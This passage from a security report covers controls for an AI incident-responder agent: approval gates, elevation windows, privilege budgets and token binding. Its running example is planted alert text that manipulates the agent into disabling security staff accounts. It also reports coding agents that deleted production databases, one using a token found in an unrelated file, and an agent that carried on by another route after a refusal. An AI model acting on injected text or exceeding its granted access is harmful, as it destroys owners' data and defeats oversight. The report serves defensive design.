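Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people reject malicious requests. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and showed each one 12 requests, half of them malicious, in one of four interfaces. The volunteers approved 55 per cent of the malicious requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43.3 per cent when they saw the exact details of the call, 32.5 per cent when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of events, and 24.2 per cent when the screen put the consequence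 into one statement. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The further gain from replacing the log with the consequence statement is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues' adjusted estimate is a drop of 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both screens let through 7 of 30. The volunteers also knew they were there to approve or deny, and every second request was bad. In the running example, only one alert in 200 is poisoned, and an approver who has seen only good requests for days will be less alert than one who has just refused something.

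Security analysts might be more careful by habit. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant deployed in a security operations centre, argues that an analyst who must answer for closing a ticket is unlikely to accept the assistant's output without checking it. However, the practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), who know how their colleagues work, named over-reliance on language models as a central concern. None of the experiments above tested working analysts on containment requests, so their refusal rate, which matters most here, is unknown.

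An approval gate also has to withstand repeated attempts. In the best result from Hossain and colleagues, people approved about 24 per cent of malicious requests. At that rate, if an attacker plants five alerts and the approver judges each resulting request independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 75 per cent. In practice, a refusal ought to make the approver suspicious of the next request, but only if the same person receives it and somebody investigates the first one. A refusal also doesn't always stop the agent. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests and watched it carry on by another route, unsure whether it still respected the intended limit.

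Some interviewees and survey respondents in the same work said they had stopped reviewing altogether because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

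### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

If too many requests tire people out, one solution is to send fewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or additional confirmation for actions with irreversible consequences. Anthropic has doubts about manual review but still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

This saves effort, but it isn't clear that people judge the remaining requests any better. Yan had 113 people, none of whom worked in software, supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action and approved 40.3 per cent of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.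 They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, and approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Part of that gap could come from the "never" rules, which had already removed some of the requests people were most likely to refuse. But the rule-writing group also blocked less overall, by about 20 percentage points after adjustment. The actions were fairly mild (the one people approved most often was a call to an airport to confirm a flight), so the percentages don't apply to disabling accounts. The results still count against the idea that people who see fewer requests will necessarily refuse more of the bad ones.

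Somebody also has to decide which actions need approval. Yan tried a language model for this and found that it would have let through 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. Sorting by type of action is a particular problem for a responder because the same type of action can be easy or hard to undo. Disabling a clerk's account is easy to undo, since staff can re-enable it in a minute, but disabling the accounts of those staff is hard to undo. The rule would have to depend on who is affected and how many accounts the responder has already disabled. Parkinson and colleagues observe that approval decisions seldom depend on what an agent already holds or how often it has asked.

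### A second approver

PIM doesn't offer two-person approval for role activation, although many fields require two signatures for high-risk changes. Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* recommends choosing two or more approvers for each role to spread the workload. For Entra roles, Microsoft says that the first person to approve or deny a request settles it, and that PIM doesn't support approval in several steps. Access packages allow a second stage, and Microsoft's *Request process and email notifications in entitlement management* describes how an unanswered request passes to alternate approvers. Within each stage, one person's decision is enough, according to Microsoft's *Approve or deny access requests in entitlement management*.

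How much a second approver adds depends on how good the first one is and whether they look at different things. If each approves 24.2 per cent of malicious requests and they judge independently, about 6 per cent get past both. If they are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who let through 86.4 per cent, about 75 per cent get past both. Independence is a generous assumption, because two people who read the same tainted justification are likely to make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has checked.

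A second approver also adds delay, because two people must be available to review the request. More legitimate requests would be refused too. Reviewers with the best interface approved 85.8 per cent of legitimate requests, so two in a row would both approve about 74 per cent, again assuming they judged independently. A responder trying to contain a real intruder would have about one justified request in four refused. Requiring two approvers makes most sense when they have different duties, for instance when one reads the request and the other calls the people whose accounts are at stake, and when the action is rare enough for the delay to be tolerable.

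### Letting urgent containment run without approval

Because the average breakout time is 29 minutes, an organisation may prefer to let the responder act immediately when an action is urgent and easy to reverse, and have a person review it afterwards. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption suspends accounts in this way. Isolating one laptop for an hour loses its owner an hour's work, which is usually less harmful than letting an intruder reach a second machine.

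However, a manipulated agent gets the same freedom. If the exemption covers disabling accounts, the attack in the running example proceeds as it would without an approval gate. Limiting the number of exempt actions reduces the damage considerably. Suppose the responder may disable three accounts an hour on its own and must ask before disabling more. The planted alert would then lead it to disable three accounts, and the fourth request would go to a person, who could see whose accounts the first three were. In a real attack on 30 accounts, the same limit would slow the responder down, and an approver would still have to answer quickly.

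Exempting security staff accounts from automatic action would protect them from this attack, but it would also protect an intruder who had taken over one of them. Anyone who approves or reviews the responder's actions needs an account that the responder can't disable, because the natural approvers in the running example belong to the same 30-person team.

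## How long an elevation lasts

When a responder can raise its own permissions, no one has to approve the change, so much of the protection must come from how soon those permissions expire. The elevation window is how long an elevated permission can be used. Microsoft lets administrators set the maximum window for Azure roles to between one and 24 hours. Compass Security finds that many organisations allow more than four hours, and that staff often don't request less time, although they could.

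A shorter window might make the responder less likely to be elevated when an attack begins, and it might also reduce how many actions the responder can take once an attack is under way. An attacker who manipulates the responder can usually avoid the first benefit by arranging for the attack to happen while the responder is elevated.

### The share of the day spent elevated

If a person activates a role once a day for an hour, an attacker who breaks into that person's session at a random moment has a one in 24 chance (about 4 per cent) of finding the role active.

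For a responder, the share depends on how often alerts arrive. Suppose that they arrive at random and independently of each other, at an average rate λ, and that each opens a window of length W. The responder is elevated at a given moment if at least one alert arrived during the preceding period of length W. The number of alerts in such a period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, with a mean of λW. The probability of no alerts is then e^(−λW), so the share of time spent elevated is:

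1 − e^(−λW)

The running example has 200 alerts a day, or 0.139 a minute. With five-minute windows, λW is 0.694 and the responder is elevated about half the time. The table also gives the shares of time spent elevated for a responder that elevates for only one alert in ten.

| Window | 20 elevations a day | 200 elevations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.4% | 13% |
| 5 minutes | 6.7% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 34% | 98.4% |
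| 1 hour | 57% | 99.98% |

A responder that elevates 200 times a day, for an hour each time, lacks its extra permissions for only about 21 seconds a day. One hour is the lowest limit Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) lets an administrator set on how long an Azure role stays active. PIM doesn't let software activate roles, but even if it did, a responder that used the full hour each time at that rate would effectively have standing access.

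Real alerts cluster more than the formula assumes. One intrusion can set off dozens together, so their windows overlap and the responder is elevated for a smaller share of the time. Even spacing would raise the share to 69 per cent for five-minute windows. The formula uses only the average window length, so a responder that gave up its role after an average of 30 seconds would be elevated 6.7 per cent of the time, even with 200 alerts a day.

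The share of time that the responder is elevated matters most against a credential thief who can use its identity only briefly, at a moment he doesn't choose. A thief whose token lasts longer can wait for the next elevation. With 200 elevations a day, that is 7.2 minutes away on average, whereas a thief targeting an administrator who is elevated for one hour a day might have to wait most of a day. The thief may also be able to trigger an elevation by setting off an alert himself.

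### When the alert opens the window

The share of the day a responder spends elevated is an average, but an attacker who manipulates the responder can trigger the elevation himself. He plants text in a log, the text becomes part of an alert, and the alert opens the window in which the responder reads it. The responder is therefore elevated when it reads his text, whether it spends 50 per cent of the day elevated or 1 per cent. Reducing the number of windows doesn't prevent this attack if his alert still opens one.

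This argument assumes that the responder can use its elevated permission in the same run in which the model reads the attacker's text. That is true if every alert triggers elevation at the start of the run. It is also true if the responder reads the alert first and decides for itself whether to elevate, because the text can influence that decision.

The assumption can fail if the responder triages alerts without elevated permission. A read-only agent might read the planted text, judge the alert harmless and close it, so the attacker has to get his alert past triage before a window opens. In Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's tests without defences, planted text changed up to a quarter of triage answers from right to wrong, so triage would probably stop some attacks and miss others. This protection depends on the agent's judgement of the alert, which a shorter window wouldn't improve.

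The responder may also read an attacker's text outside its alert work, such as in an old ticket that it summarises overnight. If it can't elevate itself during that task, it reads the text without the privileges to act on it. The same is true if only records that the attacker can't write can trigger an elevation, though that requires a rule that distinguishes real alerts from staged ones.

Separating triage from action protects the organisation only if text planted by an attacker, or something that text has altered, doesn't pass from the triage stage to the action stage. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes a software project whose triage agent had a restricted token. Text in a public bug report could still let an attacker compromise a later job with publishing rights, because the jobs shared stored files. A responder could have a similar weakness if its triage agent wrote a summary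 for an elevated agent to act on. Passing only an account name and a proposed action would keep out the attacker's text, but the account could still be the wrong one.

### How many calls fit in a window

The number of calls possible in one window is the call rate multiplied by the window's length. At one call a second, a one-hour window allows 3,600 calls and a five-minute window allows 300. The shorter window therefore allows one-twelfth as many calls, even when an attack happens during the elevation.

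The reduction is real, but it comes too late in the running example, where the attack on the security team's accounts takes 30 seconds and the window lasts five minutes. To stop the responder after three accounts, the window would have to last three seconds. A language model may need longer than that to choose its next call, and a Google Cloud grant may need minutes to take effect.

If an intruder had really taken over 30 accounts, the responder would have to make the same number and kind of calls in the same time, so any window long enough for the justified response is also long enough for the attack. Limiting the window helps when an attack needs many more calls than the responder's proper work does. For example, disabling every account in a company of 5,000 would take 83 minutes at this rate.

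The result also applies only to one window. An attacker who plants five alerts may get five windows, enough for up to 1,500 calls. A credential thief who makes ten calls a second could fit 3,000 into a single window. A direct cap on the number of operations doesn't depend on the caller's speed.

### Damage within seconds

Counting calls can also understate the damage, because a single call can do a lot of it. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent deleted the database and its backups with one call to the company's hosting provider, Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, said it took nine seconds. Customers lost reservations and new signups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

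In Crane's account, which Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes at length, the agent was doing a routine task when it came across a credential mismatch and decided, without being asked, to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had kept that token for managing web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletion. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, too late to stop a deletion that took nine seconds.

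Railway's own account supports the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the call carried a valid, long-lived token with access to the whole customer account. Railway's API deleted the data immediately, although its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the API. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the restoration took about an hour and used separate backups.

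Any practical elevation window would have been long enough for that call. Just-in-time elevation could still have helped if deletion had required a role that the agent couldn't activate, since the token for managing domains wouldn't have been enough. Railway's remedy is useful whatever permissions the caller has, because it gives people time to reverse the deletion.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who writes as alexeyondata, was watching during another incident, on 26 February 2026, which he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to deploy a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a record of what already exists. That record was on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of everything. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and fetched the old record.

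The agent unpacked the old record, which listed the live systems of an online course platform, and replaced the current one with it. Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent proposed removing everything through Terraform because that would be "cleaner and simpler", he thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command removed the platform's network, servers and database, including two and a half years of students' work, as well as the backups he could see. Amazon's support staff found another copy and restored it 24 hours later.

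Grigorev does not say how long the command ran, but he had started the deployment only about an hour earlier. A one-hour window might therefore have covered the whole session, and he saw the proposal in time to refuse it. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. Both incidents show that an agent with the necessary permission can cause serious damage before its owner understands what it is doing. No attacker was involved in either, so they are not evidence of how easily planted text can mislead an agent.

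### A budget for elevated authority

If windows can follow one another without limit, an organisation may want to cap their total. Parkinson and colleagues propose a method they call elastic least privilege. A broker outside the model decides on elevation and issues the credentials. It counts the authority the agent holds above its normal level against a budget, and takes the extra authority back when the budget runs out.

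The idea of an access budget predates AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues trace it to a 2004 report for the American intelligence community, which proposed giving staff tokens to spend on risky access to documents. Later systems relied partly on people spending slowly to avoid an audit. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the broker has to enforce the budget.

The owner gives each agent a baseline, which is the authority it holds when not elevated, and an envelope, which is the most authority it may obtain without a policy change. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which forbids some operations and some combinations of access. One forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel through which the agent can change things or send data out. An agent with all three could read an attacker's instruction, collect secrets and send them to the attacker.

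The broker grants elevated authority as a lease, which lasts until it expires or the agent gives it up. More powerful operations get shorter leases. Parkinson and colleagues suggest dividing 60 minutes by a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, so an agent could hold read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrative access for 6 minutes 40 seconds.

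While the agent holds leases, it pays for them at this rate:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the weight of one lease. The multiplier s, which Parkinson and colleagues call stiffness, is 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination of properties that the session has already acquired. If the combination has three properties, s is 1.5 once the session has one of them and 3 once it has two, and the broker always refuses the third. Each h starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made other requests recently, so requests made in a burst count for more.

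In their example, a coding agent has to repair a public software project. It has read public bug reports, so the session already contains untrusted input and s is 1.5. Reading the project's code has a weight of 1 and uses 1.5 units a minute. If the agent also asks to write to the code, it gains a channel for making changes, which raises s to 3. Reading and writing together have a weight of 4 and use 12 units a minute.

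The broker shows the model these figures in advance to encourage it to choose the plan that uses fewer units. In the example, the agent reads the code for six minutes, adds write access for six more, and then gives up both permissions. Its earlier request raises the rate slightly, to 14 units a minute, and the whole job uses 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

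The budget holds 600 units and refills at five a minute, which limits the authority the agent can hold over any period, even if it ignores how many units a lease uses. Each minute of a lease uses at least as many units as the lease's weight, because s and h are never below 1, and the budget can't fall below zero. Elevated authority multiplied by the time the agent holds it therefore can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and anything the owner adds.

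Parkinson and colleagues also simulate a coding agent manipulated by instructions, planted in a bug report, to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository (a store of code) a minute. It gets access to eight before its budget can't cover another, and the broker combines the remaining requests into one question for the owner. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight. By then it has had access to each repository for between 11 and 18 minutes, which is plenty of time to read the code.

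Under the ceiling, the broker blocks the agent from writing to a public project because the session contains untrusted input and private data. The block remains after the agent loses access to the repositories, since the model's context may still include what it read there. The session is therefore treated as containing both kinds of data until its owner discards it. A plain expiry time does not include such a rule.

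### Whether a budget would suit a responder

Suppose the responder in the running example has the same budget, and its owner classes disabling accounts as administration, with a weight of 9. The session contains untrusted input from the alert and the power to change things, so s is 3 and the first lease uses 27 units a minute. The half-minute attack on the 30 accounts succeeds and uses only 13.5 units, or about 2 per cent of a full budget.

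The budget makes more difference over a day. A full budget plus a day's refill comes to 7,800 units, which would allow at most 4 hours 49 minutes of elevation at this rate. Five-minute windows for all 200 alerts would keep the responder elevated for about 12 hours. The budget would therefore give a thief waiting for the responder to elevate fewer opportunities, but it would also leave the responder fewer chances to elevate for real work. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound limits exposure, not harm, because a disclosure can happen in seconds. They recommend that powers whose misuse can't be undone go in the ceiling or require approval for each use.

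Narrower leases would contain the attack better. Suppose each lease lets the responder disable one named account, and the responder gives it up immediately afterwards. The broker accepts a request only if the remaining budget would cover the new rate for ten minutes. If the responder makes six requests within ten seconds, the surcharge for repetition raises the rate for the sixth to about 61 units a minute, which even a full budget couldn't cover for that long. The sixth request would therefore go to the owner, after the responder had disabled five accounts. The surcharge would in effect limit the number of operations, and it would slow the responder just as much during a real takeover of 30 accounts.

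Parkinson and colleagues accept that a manipulated agent can use up its budget and block legitimate work, but they class this as an attack on availability, not a failure of safety. That distinction is harder to maintain for a security responder, because its job is to stop intruders. An attacker could trigger a burst of alerts, wait until the responder had no budget left, and then begin the real intrusion.

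The ceiling could also block a responder's ordinary work, which involves reading text that attackers can influence and changing accounts. If the owner also classes security logs as sensitive data, this work requires the forbidden combination, and the broker would never let the responder contain a threat. Parkinson and colleagues suggest either an exception that the owner approves for each use or a trusted process that cleans the data and hands it to a separate session. For a responder, cleaning would have to remove planted instructions and false facts without removing the evidence.

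*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) also proposes letting an agent's authority vary beneath a fixed ceiling, with a gate controlling the changes. It treats the ceiling, but not the gate, as a boundary that holds against an attacker, because the agent may be able to fabricate the evidence the gate relies on. An owner who expects manipulation should therefore set the ceiling on the assumption that the agent can obtain all the authority the gate might allow.

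Elastic least privilege is a proposal that has not been tested empirically. The costs and timings come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the model's behaviour visible. They don't know whether models would respond sensibly to the prices, and they fear that an agent might leave the task unfinished to save its budget. They suggest comparing agents that receive no prices, a written instruction to use little privilege, visible prices without enforcement, and visible prices with an enforced budget.

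The bound also depends on the broker controlling every route by which the agent can act. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption, since tools may hold their own credentials. The PocketOS agent violated the equivalent assumption in its own setting by finding a token in an unrelated file. A broker that had never issued that token could not have counted its use against the bound or revoked it.

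## Short-lived tokens and the right to renew them

The PocketOS agent could use the token it found in an unrelated file because that token was long-lived. A token that lasted an hour would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. Short lifetimes protect well against forgotten copies like this one, but much less against a responder that can renew its token whenever it expires.

### How software gets a token

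Entra issues tokens to software through OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs access to services. Software that runs without a user follows the client credentials flow. The application sends Entra a request containing its ID, the name of the service it wants to call, and proof of its identity. Entra replies with an access token and the number of seconds it will last, which is 3,599 in the example in Microsoft's documentation. When the token expires, the application sends the same request again.

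The proof can take three forms. The application can send a shared secret, which is in effect a long password. It can sign a short statement with its certificate's private key and send only the signed statement. Or it can send a statement signed by another identity provider that Entra has been set up to trust.

Applications that act for a person often also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without asking the person to log in again. The client credentials flow doesn't include one. Microsoft explains that an application would need its ID and secret to get a refresh token, and with those it can request another access token instead. The root credential therefore serves the same purpose as a refresh token for as long as it remains valid. An agent that works in the background for a particular user can have a refresh token. Microsoft sets no maximum age for these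 tokens, which last until someone revokes them or they go unused for 90 days.

A token request has no field for a justification. Someone activating a role in PIM may have to write one, but a responder only has to prove which application it is, however many tokens it has already requested. Its programmers may not have written the code that requests tokens, because many of Microsoft's libraries fetch new ones automatically.

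An application using this flow also can't ask for only some of its permissions for a service. It names the service, and Entra issues a token with all the permissions the application has for it. If the responder in the running example reads alerts and disables accounts through Microsoft Graph, the token it requests to read one alert also lets it disable accounts.

### Token lifetime and the elevation window

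A token's lifetime can be shorter or longer than the elevation window.

Suppose the responder has a permanent role and its tokens last five minutes. It runs day and night, so it gets 288 tokens a day and can disable accounts at any time. Nobody decides at any renewal whether it should still have the role, so it has standing access despite the short-lived tokens. Cutting the lifetime to one minute would raise the number of tokens to 1,440 a day and leave the responder's access unchanged.

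Suppose an administrator gives the responder a role from 14:00 to 15:00, and the responder gets a one-hour token at 14:59. If the service it calls relies on the permissions listed in the token, the responder can keep using the role until 15:59. Only the next token it requests will lack the permission.

Whether this happens depends on the service. One that looks up the caller's current roles at every call would refuse the responder from 15:00. But Compass Security found Graph permissions listed inside the tokens of agent identities, and Microsoft says an agent must request a new token before it can use a newly granted permission. Removing a permission probably has the same delay unless something else stops the token from working. Microsoft describes the choice of token lifetime as a trade-off between performance and how long a client keeps its access after someone disables the user's account.

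A long-lived token can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a short elevation window. By default, an Entra token lasts 75 minutes on average and 90 at most. If the responder gets a token at the end of a five-minute window, someone could still be using the permission 95 minutes after the window opened. With 20 elevations a day, five-minute windows keep the responder elevated for 6.7 per cent of the time. If it fetches a 75-minute token at the start of each window, a working elevated token exists for 65 per cent of the day, by the same formula. Deleting each token after use wouldn't affect a copy that a thief had already made.

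### Lifetimes on four platforms

The platforms that a responder might call have broadly similar default token lifetimes. Microsoft gives the figures for Entra, AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives them for temporary credentials, and Google Cloud's *Token types* gives them for service accounts. CrowdStrike's *OAuth2* describes the tokens that software needs to call the company's Falcon endpoint products.

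| Token | Default lifetime | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra application token | 60 to 90 minutes, chosen at random | 10 minutes | Just under 24 hours |
| AWS temporary credentials for a role | 1 hour | 15 minutes | A limit set on each role, from 1 to 12 hours |
| Google Cloud service-account token | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 12 hours |
| CrowdStrike Falcon token | 30 minutes | No setting in the token request | No setting in the token request |

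Some of these limits have exceptions. Microsoft can extend Entra tokens to between 24 and 28 hours for clients and services that support continuous access evaluation, a system for withdrawing tokens early. In AWS, software that uses one role to obtain another can hold the second role for only an hour at a time, even if that role's own limit is longer. Google Cloud allows tokens to last more than an hour only if the organisation changes a policy to permit it.

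Compass Security received tokens that lasted about 10 and 20 minutes when it tested agent identities in May 2026. That is much shorter than Entra's documented default for applications, and Compass Security doesn't explain the difference. The short lifetimes may be specific to agent identities or to the test setup, so an organisation should check when its own agent's tokens expire.

Shortening a token's lifetime in Entra is also harder than the table suggests. Administrators have to use a script or Microsoft Graph because the admin centre has no setting for it. An organisation-wide policy also overrides one set for a single application, so a responder configured for ten-minute tokens could still receive four-hour ones.

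Shorter tokens add little load for a single responder. With ten-minute tokens, it would make 144 token requests a day for one service, compared with about 19 at the default lifetime. It would also depend more heavily on the identity provider. If the provider went down for 15 minutes, a responder with ten-minute tokens would lose access, possibly in the middle of an incident, while one with a fresh one-hour token could keep working.

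### What can replace a stored secret

When tokens are short-lived, a thief has more reason to look for the root credential. A Falcon token lasts 30 minutes, but the responder gets it with a client ID and a secret, which CrowdStrike says can be supplied through environment variables (settings that a program reads from the system it runs on). Avirneni (2025), in *Decoupling Identity from Access*, warns that secrets loaded into automated jobs this way are hard to replace and may survive in logs or caches. A thief who found the Falcon secret in an old log could keep getting new 30-minute tokens for as long as the secret worked.

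A stolen key for a Google service account is worse in one respect, because the thief can use it to sign tokens for some Google Cloud services without contacting Google. Each token can last up to an hour, and the thief can make any number of them on his own computer. Defenders who monitor token requests won't see any, although they may notice calls made using the tokens.

With a managed identity, the responder doesn't need a stored secret. It requests tokens from a service on its own Azure machine, and Azure replaces the underlying credentials automatically. AWS similarly renews temporary credentials for software on its servers, so that a valid set is always available. The identity, its roles and the machine's right to request tokens remain in place indefinitely, so an attacker who can run programs on that machine can probably request tokens too. The attacker must keep access to the machine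 to continue requesting them, whereas someone with a stolen secret can work from anywhere.

Microsoft doesn't let organisations configure the lifetimes of managed identity tokens, so an organisation may have to choose between a managed identity, whose root credential is harder to steal, and a token that expires sooner. Protecting the root credential usually matters more, since whoever has it can replace an expired token.

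If the responder runs outside Azure, it can use workload identity federation, in which one platform accepts proof of identity issued by another. For example, Kubernetes, a system for managing software in containers, can give the responder a signed statement of its identity, which the responder presents to Entra in place of a secret. An administrator must first configure which statements Entra accepts. That trust lasts until somebody removes it, and an attacker who gained control of the Kubernetes system could produce statements that Entra would accept.

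The statement itself can be short-lived. In Google Cloud, a token obtained through workload identity federation expires when the outside statement does, so a thief who copies a statement with four minutes left can't use it to get an hour of access. The responder can get another statement from its own platform and continue.

SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying running programs from evidence about them. A component on the machine checks evidence such as the fingerprint of the program's container, which changes if anyone alters the container's contents, and then obtains a signed identity document for the program. Avirneni stresses that SPIFFE establishes identity and leaves decisions about access to other systems. If an organisation permanently links each identity to a role, the program gets that role's access every time, whatever the circumstances. Both the link and the authority that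 signs the identity documents are long-lived, even when the documents are not. Avirneni proposes a broker that decides on each request before issuing a credential.

These checks help against a thief, who would have to run the right program in the right place, but they don't detect a manipulated agent. The responder's container has the same fingerprint before and after it reads a poisoned alert, so it would still pass.

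### One credential for many agents

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, now generally available, an agent identity relies on its blueprint's credential. It gets its access token in two steps, which Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes.

First, the software authenticates as the blueprint and gives the ID of the agent identity it will act as. Entra returns an exchange token, which can only be used to get another token. Next, the software presents the exchange token as the agent's credential and names the service it needs to call. Entra checks that the exchange token came from that agent's blueprint, then issues an access token in the agent's name.

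The software can act as a different agent from the same blueprint by using the same credential and changing the agent's ID, which isn't a secret. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) gives a limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each organisation's directory. An ordinary application has only one. A thief with the blueprint's credential could act as any of its agents and may also be able to create new ones. Compass Security found that a blueprint could always create more agent identities, and that these received any permissions the blueprint was set to pass down. Disabling only the agent caught misbehaving might therefore not stop the thief.

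An attacker doesn't have to steal the existing credential, because adding another is just as effective. In Compass Security's tests, a blueprint's owner could add one, as could holders of the Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator roles, but an agent's sponsor couldn't. In one test, the access token lasted only ten minutes, but the new secret used to obtain it was valid for a year and could be used to get new tokens throughout that time.

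The blueprint can also belong to another organisation, such as a vendor that supplies the same responder to many customers. The agent identities are in the customers' directories, but the vendor controls the credential that authenticates them. Datadog Security Labs points out that a secret added to the blueprint in the vendor's directory works in every customer's directory where the blueprint has agents. A customer that carefully limits its own administrators still depends on how well the vendor protects its blueprint.

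Keeping the credential in one place does have advantages. Datadog Security Labs notes that nobody can add a credential to an individual agent identity, so an attacker can't take over an agent that way, as they sometimes can with an ordinary service principal. Defenders also have fewer credentials to protect and replace. Microsoft recommends a managed identity as the blueprint's credential and advises using client secrets only for development. A managed identity leaves no stored secret to copy, but anything that can use the identity can still act as any of the agents.

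This matters when a responder's owners have split it into a read-only triage agent and another that can disable accounts. If both come from one blueprint and run in a process that can use the blueprint's credential, the split may exist only in the directory. An attacker who took over the process through the triage agent could request a token for the other agent. Giving each agent its own blueprint and running them on separate machines would make this attack much harder.

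### What expiry does to each attacker

If a responder normally replaces its tokens as they expire and a thief copies one at a random moment, the stolen copy has, on average, half its lifetime left. That is about 38 minutes for a default Entra token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. The shorter token is clearly better against a thief who wants to read the company's records for days, or who finds the token in a log a week later.

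A short token lifetime is less useful against the attack in the running example, which disables 30 accounts in half a minute at one call a second. A five-minute token stolen at a random moment has at least 30 seconds left nine times out of ten, so a thief who is ready to act will usually have time to disable all 30 accounts. At ten calls a second, he would need only three seconds.

A thief who took the root credential can repeat the attack whenever he likes. Shorter-lived tokens make him request new ones more often, which gives the defenders more chances to notice requests from an unfamiliar address, if they log token requests and check the log. His access continues until they replace the credential or disable the identity, and even then his last token may work until it expires.

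The attacker who manipulates the agent doesn't have to handle tokens. If the responder's token expires halfway through the 30 accounts, its software can fetch another and continue with the sixteenth. The renewal may never appear in the model's context. A stricter system could renew the token only while the responder has an open alert, but in this attack the attacker has created one.

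## Protecting tokens from theft

A thief who copies a five-minute token can still use it until it expires. An organisation can make the copy useless by tying the token to a key that the thief doesn't have. It can also make copying harder by keeping the credential where the agent can't access it.

### Bearer tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a post on the security firm ERNW's blog, Insinuator, explains that a service checks an Entra token without contacting Entra. The check does not depend on who sent the token, so a stolen copy also passes.

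Microsoft lists network proxies, routers and server logs among the places where thieves find copies of tokens. The responder also has to send its token to every service it calls. In *RFC 9449*, an internet standard, Fett, Campbell and colleagues point out that a compromised service could try the token on other services. A token can name the only service that should accept it, but they say many organisations have found this too cumbersome to set up.

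### Certificate-bound tokens

A certificate-bound token works only for a caller who proves possession of a particular private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *RFC 8705*, define a way to do this with mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Usually only the server presents a certificate, a file containing its public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same. For a responder, the process has four steps:

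1. The responder connects to the identity provider and presents its certificate. It signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, which proves that it holds the key.
2. The provider computes a hash of the certificate, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the certificate. It puts the hash in the token and signs the token, so nobody can swap in a different hash.
3. The responder connects to the service it wants to call, using the same certificate, and proves again that it holds the key.
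4. The service computes the hash of the certificate on the connection and compares it with the hash in the token. If they differ, it refuses the request.

A thief who presents the stolen token with his own certificate fails at step 4. He could instead present a copy of the responder's certificate, which isn't secret, but he fails at step 3 because he can't sign without the private key.

The service has to request a certificate while the connection is being opened, before the token arrives. Its operators therefore need to know in advance which callers will use bound tokens, and may give those callers a separate address. Many organisations end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over several servers. The load balancer must pass the certificate details on securely, and the standard doesn't specify how. When the responder renews its certificate, tokens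 bound to the old one stop working and it has to request new tokens.

Binding is separate from how the responder logs in. A responder that proves its identity to Entra with a certificate still gets a bearer token unless somebody has also set up binding. A provider could also let a responder log in with a shared secret and bind the token to whatever certificate the responder presents. Anyone who stole that secret could then request a token bound to their own certificate. To protect the root credential as well, the responder should log in with the private key for the certificate the token is bound to, and keep that key in hardware that doesn't release it.

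### Signing each request

In RFC 9449, Fett and colleagues define an alternative, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which puts the proof in each request instead of in the connection. The responder generates a key pair and, when it asks for a token, proves that it holds the private key. The provider binds the token to the public key. For every later call, the responder signs a short statement, called a proof, and attaches it to the request.

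The proof covers the type of request (such as reading or updating), the web address without its query string, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature, confirms that the token is bound to the signing key, and compares the other details with the request.

DPoP is easier to introduce because the service doesn't have to request a client certificate while the connection is opening. Fett and colleagues designed it partly for applications that run in web browsers, where client certificates work badly. But a standard proof doesn't cover the body of the request. If an identity platform used a single address for disabling accounts and read the account's name from the body, the responder's signature would cover the instruction to disable an account but not which account to disable. TLS normally stops anyone from changing the name in transit.

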